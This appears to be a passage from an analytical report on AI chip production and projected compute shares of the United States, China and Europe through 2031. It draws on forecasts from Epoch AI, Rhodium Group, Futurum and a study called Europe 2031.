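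In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China makes 2 million memory wafers a month by the end of 2030 and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. If Huawei's output rises steadily from 1 million in 2028, and other Chinese designers make about a third of the domestic total, China would add 30 to 44 million H100e from 2028 to 2030.

If Nvidia's output stays at about 100 million H100e a year from 2028 and remains 60% of world supply, the world would add 500 million H100e over the same three years. The United States would add 350 million of these if its share is 70%. The American lead would then be 8 to 12 times, which is between Rhodium Group's two results for strict enforcement. This rough calculation suggests that a lead of only 5 times requires either more Chinese chips than in Epoch AI's optimistic case or much slower growth in the United States.

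*Escape Velocity*, by the technology analysis firm Futurum, is more optimistic about China's technology. It forecasts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers for AI processors in 2027–2028 and for the newest class of HBM in 2028. Its best evidence is Huawei's AI chip revenue, which grew from $340 million in the third quarter of 2023 to $4.73 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. That is growth of about 3.2-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the world's new compute since 2024.

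Extrapolating from that growth is risky, because Huawei achieved it partly with foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects that through 2030, SMIC's best process will fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC's. Huawei's own plans don't include a chip close to Nvidia's B200 until late 2028, four years after the B200 came out.

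Europe 2031 also forecasts that China's share, measured by electric power, will grow from about 11% now to 15% in 2031. By the same measure, it forecasts 2031 shares of a little under 70% for the United States, slightly above 5% for Europe (after a brief rise to 8% in 2028), and around 11% for all other countries. If China's chips stay as inefficient relative to others as they are now, 15% of the power would give it only about 7% of the compute.

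The forecast also includes a scenario in which Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and its share reaches 15% by 2031. Most of that gain comes from the United States, whose share falls by about 9 percentage points, while China's falls by about 1.5.

Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's stock of AI compute, measured in power, will be growing only 1.25-fold a year by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Only a fifth of the stock would then be new each year. A country with 5% of the stock would need 10% of the new supply to reach 6% in a year.
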